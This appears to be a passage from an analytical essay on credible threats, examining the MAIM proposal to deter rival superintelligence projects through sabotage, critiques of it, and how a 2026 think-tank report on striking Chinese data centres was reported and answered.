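| Timing | Just before an election, budget vote or party congress | Just before the rival can take the forbidden step |
| Private messages to the rival | None, or messages that play the threat down | The same condition, with more detail and an assurance |
| Matching preparations | Nothing changes in the armed forces | Units, weapons and civil defence move into place |

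Private messages and preparations deserve the most weight, because a speaker who only wants applause has little reason for either. They are also the hardest for outsiders to observe, so journalists usually have to judge by the first three marks alone.

The channel a leader chooses for a threat is particularly easy to misread. If Fearon is right about audience costs, a leader who wants to deter a foreign rival has good reason to speak on domestic television. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) extends this idea to street protests. Protests are risky for an authoritarian government and hard to suppress, so a rival can learn something from whether the government allows them.

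Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that public anger can strengthen a government's threats even without protests. In 2012 China and the Philippines confronted each other over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Chubb finds that a wave of online nationalism in China drew attention to China's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China took control. The Chinese government was also visibly restraining the anger, which strengthened its assurances because it suggested that the government could hold back if the Philippines gave way.

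Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* raises the possibility that outbursts of nationalist anger provoke the target and strengthen its will to resist. Foreign officials might also conclude that a government's loud public statements are for show.

Vague conditions can also mislead. A leader who means to deter may keep a threat vague to preserve freedom to act, while one who wants applause may name a precise red line because it makes a better speech. Rezaei chose an American broadcaster for his threat against data centres, which suggests a foreign audience, but he left its condition vague.

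Timing is weak evidence that a threat is meant for the home audience, because elections, budgets and anniversaries are so frequent that almost any statement falls near one. Preparations are also an unreliable guide to whether a threat is serious, because governments can stage them for photographers, while a cyberattack or an act of sabotage may require none that a satellite could see. A lack of newspaper reports about private messages also doesn't prove that none were sent.

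A government can also use talk aimed at its own public to prepare for war, because it needs people to accept the losses. One analysis of more than 10,000 articles in *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, covered 22 crises and disputes between 1949 and 2020. The more important the articles made a dispute sound, the more likely China was to escalate soon afterwards. The articles were meant for domestic readers, but a foreign official who dismissed them as propaganda for that reason might have missed a warning.

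Rivals can also overreact to threats made for a home audience. Medvedev's statements have most of the marks of mobilisation, and many Europeans treat him as a joke. Yet on 1 August 2025, after Medvedev had alluded online to a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles automatically, Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines in case the statements were "more than just that". Trump's announcement was also public, and some of his voters liked to see him stand up to Russia.

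## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for governments to threaten to sabotage the AI projects of rivals that pull ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company Scale AI. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one itself. Critics soon found weaknesses in the idea, and that September *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered several of these critics by name.

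### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether or not it kept control of the technology.
2. Rivals can detect a project to build superintelligence, and can disable it.
3. Every government that could start such a project knows this and expects its rivals to act.
4. So no government makes the attempt.

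A state with superintelligence would be dangerous partly because it could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" to describe a state that could overpower others but would still fear nuclear retaliation. With a "strategic monopoly", it could escape retaliation too, perhaps by locating every enemy missile submarine. A state could gain such an advantage quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. If that made research ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The state might also lose control of its AI in the process, which would endanger every other country.

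Rivals could escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the project's builder would struggle to protect itself. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to spies and hackers.

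They think the stalemate needs no treaty as long as governments recognise the position they are in. They don't expect it to last for decades, but it would delay superintelligence while states worked out inspections they could trust.

### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, but they also tell governments how to maintain it. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction of what states will do or a recommendation.

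The description could be partly true even if no government had ever mentioned MAIM. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it as part of their job, so a country that raced ahead might have its project damaged. But secret preparations cannot deter a government that doesn't know about them. Deterrence needs something closer to common knowledge, in which each side knows that the other is ready to act, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, writing in a caption that MAIM can describe the current situation "once MAIM is common knowledge". Wildeford and Delaney say that MAIM isn't common knowledge yet.

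The recommendations are meant to create that knowledge and keep the stalemate safe. They call on governments to make the escalation ladder clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also call for large data centres to be built far from cities, and for governments to agree not to fortify those centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

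Hendrycks and colleagues do not draft the announcement a government would have to make. The announcement would need to state which activity the government would treat as a bid for dominance, how it would probably respond, and which AI work it would leave alone. Without that last assurance, a company running an ordinary chatbot would have as much to fear as a laboratory automating its research. The announcement would also have to come from a head of government or appear in a published doctrine, because an essay by private citizens cannot commit a government to act.

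The rival's leaders would be the main audience, but they may not run the project. American companies own the leading American AI systems, so a Chinese threat would amount to a demand that Washington restrain private firms. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, suggests that a government might let its companies press ahead because it fears that stepping in would lose the country its lead. Voters would also hear a public threat. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians could portray negotiation under a Chinese threat as weakness or as giving in to blackmail. That is a reason to announce the general policy publicly and discuss particular projects privately, and Hendrycks and Khoja do want detailed, continuing talks between states.

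### How much a lead would threaten rivals

Fearon, who developed the theory of audience costs, doubts that a lead in AI would put a nuclear-armed rival at anyone's mercy. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, but Fearon uses the term to include superintelligence too.

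To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all its enemy's weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of those launched in reply. Either would require thousands of machines and people to work correctly the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. Even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate the odds of success, because nobody has data on such an attack. Meanwhile, the enemy could add decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, or find ways to deliver a bomb without a missile.

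Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country that fell behind in AI could still bid in the same way if its nuclear forces were well protected.

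This affects whether a threat is credible, because a government will risk sabotage only if it expects to lose a great deal by doing nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders would lose 100 if the United States came to dominate them and 200 in a war over sabotage. They see a 50% chance that an American project will lead to domination, and a 60% chance that sabotage would prevent this. Sabotage then saves them 30 on average, so it is worth attempting only if the chance that it starts a war is below 15%. If they agree with Fearon and put the chance of domination at 10%, sabotage saves them only 6 and the chance of war must be below 3%, so Washington would have good reason to doubt their threat.

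Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss Fearon's chapter, which came out the same month. They argue that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and that the ability to invent faster than everyone else matters more than any particular weapon. Fearon's chapter contains a partial answer, which is that an invention has to pass through factories, training and military organisations before it can change a war, and this gives rivals time to respond. He admits that he has no answer to some imaginable abilities, such as brainwashing a country's leaders. But he thinks analysts cannot usefully discuss policy if they may assume any ability that the laws of physics allow.

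The lead might also be small. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States and think it could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Theories of bargaining cannot settle this disagreement about how fast AI can improve AI.

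Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in Kreps and colleagues that a government may attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to become invincible. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, although companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so. He also doubts that China necessarily wants to stop American progress. It might prefer to let the Americans make the discoveries, then copy them and use them better. A government with that plan would want spies inside an American laboratory, and if it sabotaged the laboratory it would lose discoveries it hoped to copy.

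### Red lines for AI projects

A red line is the point at which a threatener says it will act. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern this line. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, and the threatener must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The threatener must also be able and willing to act, the harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must respond to harms and benefits.

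Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He thinks this would go on for months and that rivals could see and disrupt it. MIRI objects that it might happen too fast for a foreign government to notice and respond. AI also takes over research gradually, so each step may look too small to justify an attack. A company could approach the line unintentionally, because a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this through spies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a publication that Hendrycks edits, likewise argues that a rival's progress is harder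 to observe than the proposal assumes.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular because a state that cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line cannot convincingly threaten sabotage for crossing it. To obtain inspections, the state would have to threaten something else, such as assets that have little to do with dangerous AI.

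The rival would also have reasons to refuse inspectors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the RAND volume, note that military and civilian AI look almost identical from outside. An inspector who saw enough to tell them apart would also see commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied, though they call the idea speculative.

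In reply to the doubts about red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja consider "AGI" too loose to be a useful threshold, but they say governments could start with a rough line and refine it in talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

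The comparison with the power grid supports keeping threats vague, but it does not solve the problem of detection. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a foreign government might not notice that a company had stopped relying on human researchers. The grid's survival is also weak evidence that the American threat worked, since rivals may not have wanted to start a war by attacking it anyway.

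Mueller points out that an exact line also lets a rival safely go right up to it. This is a bigger problem for AI than for an invasion if, as MIRI fears, very little separates permitted research from the dangerous kind. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. The table compares the possible lines; its judgements of visibility are rough.

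| Possible red line | Visibility to a foreign government | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems doing AI research without people | Low without spies or inspectors | Little time to respond |
| A particular dangerous ability, such as expert-level virology | Depends on tests inside the company | Hard to predict, and may appear after training |
| "AGI" | Unclear, since people define it differently | Too vague to guide either side |
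| A large concentration of advanced chips | Fairly high | Also limits harmless AI |
| Production of advanced chips | Fairly high | Halts progress long before the danger arises |

The red lines that are easiest to see require the rival to give up the most. A government might agree not to fully automate its AI research, but giving up large data centres would mean losing much of what it hopes to gain from AI. It would have more reason to resist, so the threatener would need a more frightening threat.

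A long stalemate might also be dangerous. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from the period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. MAIM would deliberately prolong that period. Miles Brundage, another contributor, sees speed as the danger because racing developers neglect safety and security. If he is right, the delay could be worth some extra uncertainty.

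### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that its attempt will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it would end up worse off even if it succeeded. MAIM relies mainly on denial, so sabotage would have to work most of the time.

MIRI doubts that sabotaging a rival's AI project would work. Developers watch a model's training closely and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but by MIRI's account this slowed both sides without stopping either. The sample is small, as MIRI acknowledges, and the players could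 only guess how well sabotage would work.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere. Mazarr thinks neither superpower could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect better algorithms and chips to eventually let developers match today's most advanced systems without huge data centres. They conclude that sabotage could delay progress but not halt it permanently.

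A threat of sabotage also gives the rival little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having someone destroy it. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage works 60% of the time, the rival still gains 30 on average by trying. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time for the rival to expect a loss. If the threatening state would also do 50 of damage elsewhere, whether or not the sabotage worked, a success rate above 40% would be enough. This is why MIRI expects a state that wanted to make MAIM effective to move from denial towards punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

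Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Escalating interference would show a rival how worried others were and raise its costs. If the threatener reserved the most severe sabotage for the riskiest methods, the rival might choose safer ones. They also think AI projects are currently easy targets, because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

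Hendrycks and colleagues originally wrote that a state seeking a monopoly must assume that rivals will disable its project before it is nearly complete. The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja makes a more modest claim, that sabotage makes the race slower and perhaps safer, although they still doubt that any state would carry on at all costs once it expected to be sabotaged. A slower race may be worth having, but a government that expects only delay has less reason to give up.

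They also argue that a rival would confirm its hostile intentions by protecting its project and refusing to negotiate. That inference is unreliable because a country threatened with sabotage may hide or harden its projects simply to protect them, as the UAE planned to do with its AI campus.

Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that, for MAIM to work, security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI system but weak enough for rival states to observe the project and sabotage it. They think projects are probably easy to observe and sabotage today, because the most advanced systems need many thousands of chips, but that this could change. Companies could weaken MAIM simply by improving security to protect their trade secrets, even if no government decided to abandon it.

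### The risk of war

A country whose AI project is threatened can threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If Washington expected this, it would treat their threat of sabotage as a bluff, perhaps wrongly. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could also openly reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any attack while hardening its projects and concealing their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

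A promise to answer sabotage with sabotage would be less effective. Mueller observes that a country losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy its rival's, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. The leading country would have to threaten something its rival valued more, which would make the dispute more dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about what would happen if the milder options stopped working. AI might help companies fix weaknesses in their software and catch spies. A state that could no longer interfere quietly would have to threaten missile strikes or drop the threat. If its rival had started hiding its work, the state might bomb a data centre, wrongly believing that the most advanced system was there. The two writers add that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that in any such arrangement one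 of them may be unaware of the threat.

They do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. Hendrycks and Khoja rely heavily on this comparison with an unrestrained race. They argue that most complaints about MAIM are complaints about the race to superintelligence itself, since frightened governments with poor information might attack whether or not anyone had agreed on an escalation ladder. They also answer critics who say that attacking data centres is unacceptable while training an AI system is normal business. They write that people in 1930 would have found MAD absurd, and that norms will change again once governments understand what superintelligence could do.

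Their reply is persuasive about fear and misjudgement, since a race could produce both without MAIM. But a standing policy of sabotage adds its own dangers. Mazarr argues that MAD was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. MAIM, however, requires states to be ready to attack first. A government might also have to act early, because a rival that reached superintelligence could use it to block the attack. Mazarr fears that both sides would become almost paranoid about each other.

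Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD in this way, and compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its experience is weak evidence of how the United States or China would react to an attack on their most valuable technology.

As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China publicly promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence and making their own systems harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making American AI more resilient, in order to deter conflict. Governments that distrust each other have little reason to believe a promise not to attack, as Mazarr more or less admits. Resilience would matter more, because a state that could recover from sabotage would have less need to trust the promise.

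### Secrecy and credibility

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project through hidden access to its computers is hard to make believable. A government can test a missile in public and still have working missiles, but once a rival learns how an intruder got into its computers, it can close the gap. If the government keeps its access secret, the rival has little reason to believe the threat, because a government with no access could make the same one.

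Suppose a government has a 70% chance of disabling a rival's project, but the rival thinks the chance is only 20%. The government proves its ability by revealing one of its methods. The rival repairs the weakness that method exploited, and the chance falls to 30%. The rival now fears sabotage slightly more, but the government has lost more than half of its real ability to carry it out.

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argued in 2020 that a state's decision to reveal a secret military capability depends on how well the rival could counter it and on whether the state has something similar in reserve. By that reasoning, a government that has many separate ways of interfering with an AI project can reveal one, but a government that has only one should keep it secret. Revealing one is risky even for a government with many, because a company that finds one intruder will look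 for others.

Covert sabotage might serve as the proof. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2017 that secret operations can be credible messages to the governments that detect them, because the sender spends resources and risks exposure and retaliation. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's idea that early sabotage could show a rival it had crossed a line. But the rival has to realise that it has been sabotaged, work out who did it, and understand what the saboteur wants. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise many attacks as ordinary failures. A developer that blamed its own software would try again without realising it had been warned.

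Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage will be deterred whoever is responsible. That may be true when deterrence rests on a general fear that projects will fail, but a demand requires attribution, since a government cannot negotiate with an unknown attacker or ask it for an assurance. Mueller points out in his chapter that anonymity also makes the saboteur harder to deter, though attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

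Some demonstrations reveal less that a rival can use to defend itself. Iran's video of Stargate UAE, for example, exposed a weakness in a half-finished data centre that the builders could not move. A country with a record of successful sabotage can rely on its reputation without revealing its current methods. Private messages keep the proof from the public, but the rival can still use it to improve its defences.

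A public threat is easiest to believe when it concerns missiles or trade restrictions, because the rival can already see that the speaker has them. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war but much harder to threaten convincingly.

### Whether any government has made this threat

MAIM would require a government to say that it will sabotage a rival's AI project if the project becomes too advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja and their critics at MIRI cite no official American or Chinese threat of this kind, and neither do Mazarr or Wildeford and Delaney. In April 2025 MIRI asked why the world was not already seeing threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Iran has officially threatened data centres, but its stated conditions were American attacks on Iran, not AI progress.

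Mazarr later judged that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

The lack of a known public threat counts against the claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because that claim requires each government to know that the other is ready to act. It does not prove that no threat or sabotage has occurred, since either government may have sent private warnings and outsiders might mistake successful sabotage for a technical failure.

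The United States also has a reason not to announce such a policy. As long as it leads in AI, its own projects would be the main targets, and adopting MAIM as doctrine would help make attacks on them seem legitimate.

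## Calls for strikes by people outside government

A government that has never threatened a rival's AI projects can appear to have done so when someone else in the country writes about attacking them. The rival's officials must then decide whether the writer speaks only for himself or knows what his government is planning. In September 2026 Chinese readers had to make this judgement about Jacob Stokes, an American analyst who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. He had recommended in a report that the United States rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI. Within ten days, Chinese media were describing the report as a proposal to bomb China's data centres, and a prominent commentator was calling for missile strikes on American soil if the United States ever did so.

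### What Stokes wrote

Stokes is deputy head of the Indo-Pacific security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, he assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or soon will, and asks how it would change the rivalry between the United States and China.

One of Stokes's nine recommendations is a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. In such an exercise, officials play out an imagined crisis to see what choices they would face, without committing to any action. But a suspicious reader could point out that the wording omits "whether". He also advised the government to prepare to steal AGI technology if China got it first, and to set up diplomatic channels with China to discuss AI.

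Journalists found the discussion of attacks in the body of the CNAS report. The summary and introduction on the CNAS website do not contain the words "strike", "bomb" or "kinetic", so someone who read only those pages could conclude that journalists had invented it. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes what Stokes called the final and most dangerous option, "destroying things with missiles and bombs". According to *Съветник на Обама*, from the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, he added that bombing would cross a threshold that the two countries had never crossed.

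Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September. The Shanghai news site Guancha reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. That assessment would be real preparation, although the officials doing it might well decide that an attack could never be justified.

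His own report gives them reasons to decide that. He argues that AGI would not automatically give either country dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He also warns that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight. That would make it hard to know when to attack, as critics of MAIM have pointed out.

### From "consider" to "bomb"

Most of the world learned of the report from a 4 September story in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The blogger ludditus quoted its headline in *Quick Luddite Notes*: "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". The headline was a defensible summary of Stokes's remarks, but it put the strikes first, which the CNAS summary had left out.

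Other outlets dropped "consider" the same day. Guancha reported in its headline that the think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres, although its article began more accurately by saying that the report discussed such attacks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), calls the strikes a "recommendation". Software wrote the entry, and a notice says it does not represent the OECD's views, but a busy official might still take it for an authoritative record. A week later, WinFuture told German readers in the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) that the United States "should" bomb the data centres.

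Paraphrasing Stokes, Wilkins wrote that the United States "could" try to sabotage the leading state's systems, which describes an option, while TechRadar wrote that it "should", which is advice. Both began quoting Stokes just after that word, so neither article shows which verb he used. "Could" seems more likely, because a "laggard state" might be either the United States or China, and Stokes would hardly have been advising China to sabotage American AI. TechRadar also said that he suggested "a rapid escalation" to bombing if cyberattacks failed, but the sentence it quoted in support is only a warning about how dangerous bombing would be.

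Both articles also said that Stokes considered AGI inevitable. He had only assumed this for the sake of the analysis, and he wrote that AGI might never become the main goal of China's AI community. The mistake makes a contingency plan sound like a plan for something he expects to happen.

Guancha kept Stokes's word "preventive" for a strike before China had AGI. In English, Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called it a "preemptive strike". "Preventive" was the right word because the technology did not yet exist. Global Times probably didn't change the word to sound more alarming, since people generally find a preemptive strike easier to excuse than a preventive one. Many writers use the two words interchangeably. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, refers to "preemptive sabotage".

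A second change may have come from translation. Stokes had said that earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and then worked backwards "from the science to the policy implications". Global Times quoted this phrase and called it an admission that "policy impact" had been the aim from the start. Guancha had translated "implications" as *yingxiang*, which can also mean "influence" or "impact". A Global Times writer working from a Chinese version could easily have mistaken a remark about how to analyse a technology for an admission of political motives.

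| Date in 2026 | Text | Wording | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Stokes's summary (CNAS) | "Conduct a scenario exercise" | Rehearse an intervention |
| 4 September | South China Morning Post headline (ludditus) | "Urged to consider military strikes" | Think about strikes |
| 4 September | Wilkins | "Calls for" readiness drills, "up to and including" strikes | Prepare for strikes |
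| 4 September | Guancha headline, translated | Think tank "proposes attacking" data centres | Attack |
| 4 September | OECD | "Proposes Military Strikes" | Attack |
| September | Global Times | "Advocate" strikes, "preemptive strike" | Attack |
| 11 September | WinFuture headline, translated | "Should bomb" | Attack |

At least one later account was at least as accurate as the earlier ones. On 6 September, the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 explained in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) that Stokes did not assume China would get AGI first. It listed several of his other recommendations and described the strikes as one option among many. It also reported his admission that strikes could lead to full-scale war between the two countries.

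### How readers judged his authority

Stokes cannot order a strike, so Chinese writers looked for signs that he spoke for people who could. Global Times pointed to his time in the White House. It also noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy there, and that CNAS has long advised the government on China. People in Washington often move between think tanks and government, and the newspaper thought Stokes's ideas might eventually enter government with them.

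Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, drew a stronger conclusion from the same facts. In a post that the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News summarised in *胡錫進* (2026), he called Stokes a typical mainstream scholar who had been through this revolving door. He thought Stokes represented an extreme circle willing to do anything to preserve American dominance.

TechRadar made Stokes sound even more authoritative by calling him "a US national security officer" in its opening summary, as if he still worked for the government. Its headline correctly described him as a former official.

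Other Chinese commentators did not treat the report as official. Guancha wrote that a think-tank report was not an American government decision, but that discussing military strikes so openly would poison relations anyway. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, saw the report as a sign of American impatience and did not suggest that an attack was coming. In Kankan News's *人工智能专家* (2026), he said that Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon, when it would be a foundation for almost all future technology, as the internet is now.

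A reader's assumptions about think tanks can matter more than anything in the report, and two analysts who both reason correctly can draw very different conclusions from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two Chinese analysts each see a 10% chance that Washington is seriously considering strikes, and a 60% chance that a report like this would appear if it is. The first knows that American think tanks write about almost everything, so he puts the chance of such a report at 40% even if the government has no such plans. The report should raise his estimate only to about 14%. The second believes that well-connected institutes seldom publish such ideas without official encouragement, so he puts the chance of a report without such plans at 5%, and his estimate should rise to about 57%.

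Western readers of Chinese texts face the same problem. The translator's notes in *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* judge an article in the Chinese army's newspaper by its authors' careers. Both are affiliated with China's National Defense University, which trains the country's most senior commanders. One, Hu Xiaofeng, was a major general and designed the army's first large-scale computer war-gaming system. The translator concludes that when Hu writes about AGI in the newspaper, "it is not futurism". This inference is stronger than the one about Stokes because the university and the newspaper both belong to the armed forces. Even so, a professor at a military university cannot order an attack, and may be trying to win over his superiors.

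Stokes's career is weak evidence of what the government was planning in 2026. According to Dir.bg, he advised Joe Biden on national security when Biden was vice president, but he wrote the report under Donald Trump's administration. He might well know how American officials think about such problems, but there is little reason to think Trump's advisers had told him their plans. Global Times's concern about the future was better founded, since another administration might hire him or borrow his ideas.

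### Hu Xijin's threat in return

Hu answered with his own threat on the evening of 4 September. He wrote that if the United States attacked data centres in China, China should treat it as a declaration of war. It should first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, but he thought this would not be enough, so it should also attack the American mainland. It could do so with a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile, at a cost of a few hundred million yuan, which he said the country could easily afford.

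He said he did not want a war, and argued that firmness and thorough preparation would make one less likely. If Americans believed they could destroy Chinese data centres without a comparable reply, he wrote, nobody could rule out an attack. He didn't discuss a danger of this kind of deterrence. American radar operators who saw an intercontinental missile coming could not tell that its warhead was conventional, and the president might have to decide how to respond before it landed.

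Hu also urged China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible, ahead of the Pentagon's forecast that it would pass that number by 2030. United Daily News noted that he had made this demand many times before, so he was using Stokes's report as a new argument for a position he already held.

Neither Hu nor Stokes can order a missile strike. But an American who wanted to show that China was planning to attack the United States could point to Hu's years at a party newspaper, much as Hu had pointed to Stokes's time in government. In this way, two private citizens could each give the other's government reasons for alarm.

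None of these Chinese articles quotes an official responding to Stokes, and none quotes anyone in the American government. China's foreign ministry does respond to acts of the US government. For example, Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear* reports that a ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, condemned an American announcement about seizing internet domains from alleged Chinese hackers. Lin was answering a question at a press conference, so the difference may only reflect what journalists chose to ask.

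On 16 September the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, called for international cooperation on AI and warned against a "zero-sum mindset". Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026) reports his speech but does not mention Stokes. The two governments were preparing for AI talks and for a meeting between Trump and Xi that month, so Beijing had a reason to leave complaints to newspapers and retired editors. A formal protest would also have treated a private report as American policy. Silence was therefore sensible even if Chinese officials were worried, so it is weak evidence of what they believed.

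### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had written openly about air strikes on data centres three years earlier. He thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published in March 2023, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would shut down the biggest clusters of AI chips, limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and track every advanced chip sold. The ban would also apply to the United States and its armed forces.

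To enforce the agreement, Yudkowsky wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined. He wrote that governments should fear a violation more than a war between nations, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

At a White House press briefing the day after the article appeared, a Fox News reporter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and other people in the room laughed. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, gave a general answer about the administration's work on AI, and no one asked her about the air strikes.

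Elsewhere the strikes became the best-known part of the article. People often shortened Yudkowsky's position to "bomb the data centres" and left out the treaty, and some thought he was calling for nuclear attacks on data centres. He denied proposing a nuclear first strike. In a note he added to the article online, he explained his bluntness by arguing that laws and treaties ultimately depend on force, and that anyone who proposes one should say plainly that enforcing it could require violence.

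In his clarification, he answered readers who thought he wanted violence for its own sake, but he also confirmed that he was willing to risk a war. Anyone who objected to that risk still had good reason to object.

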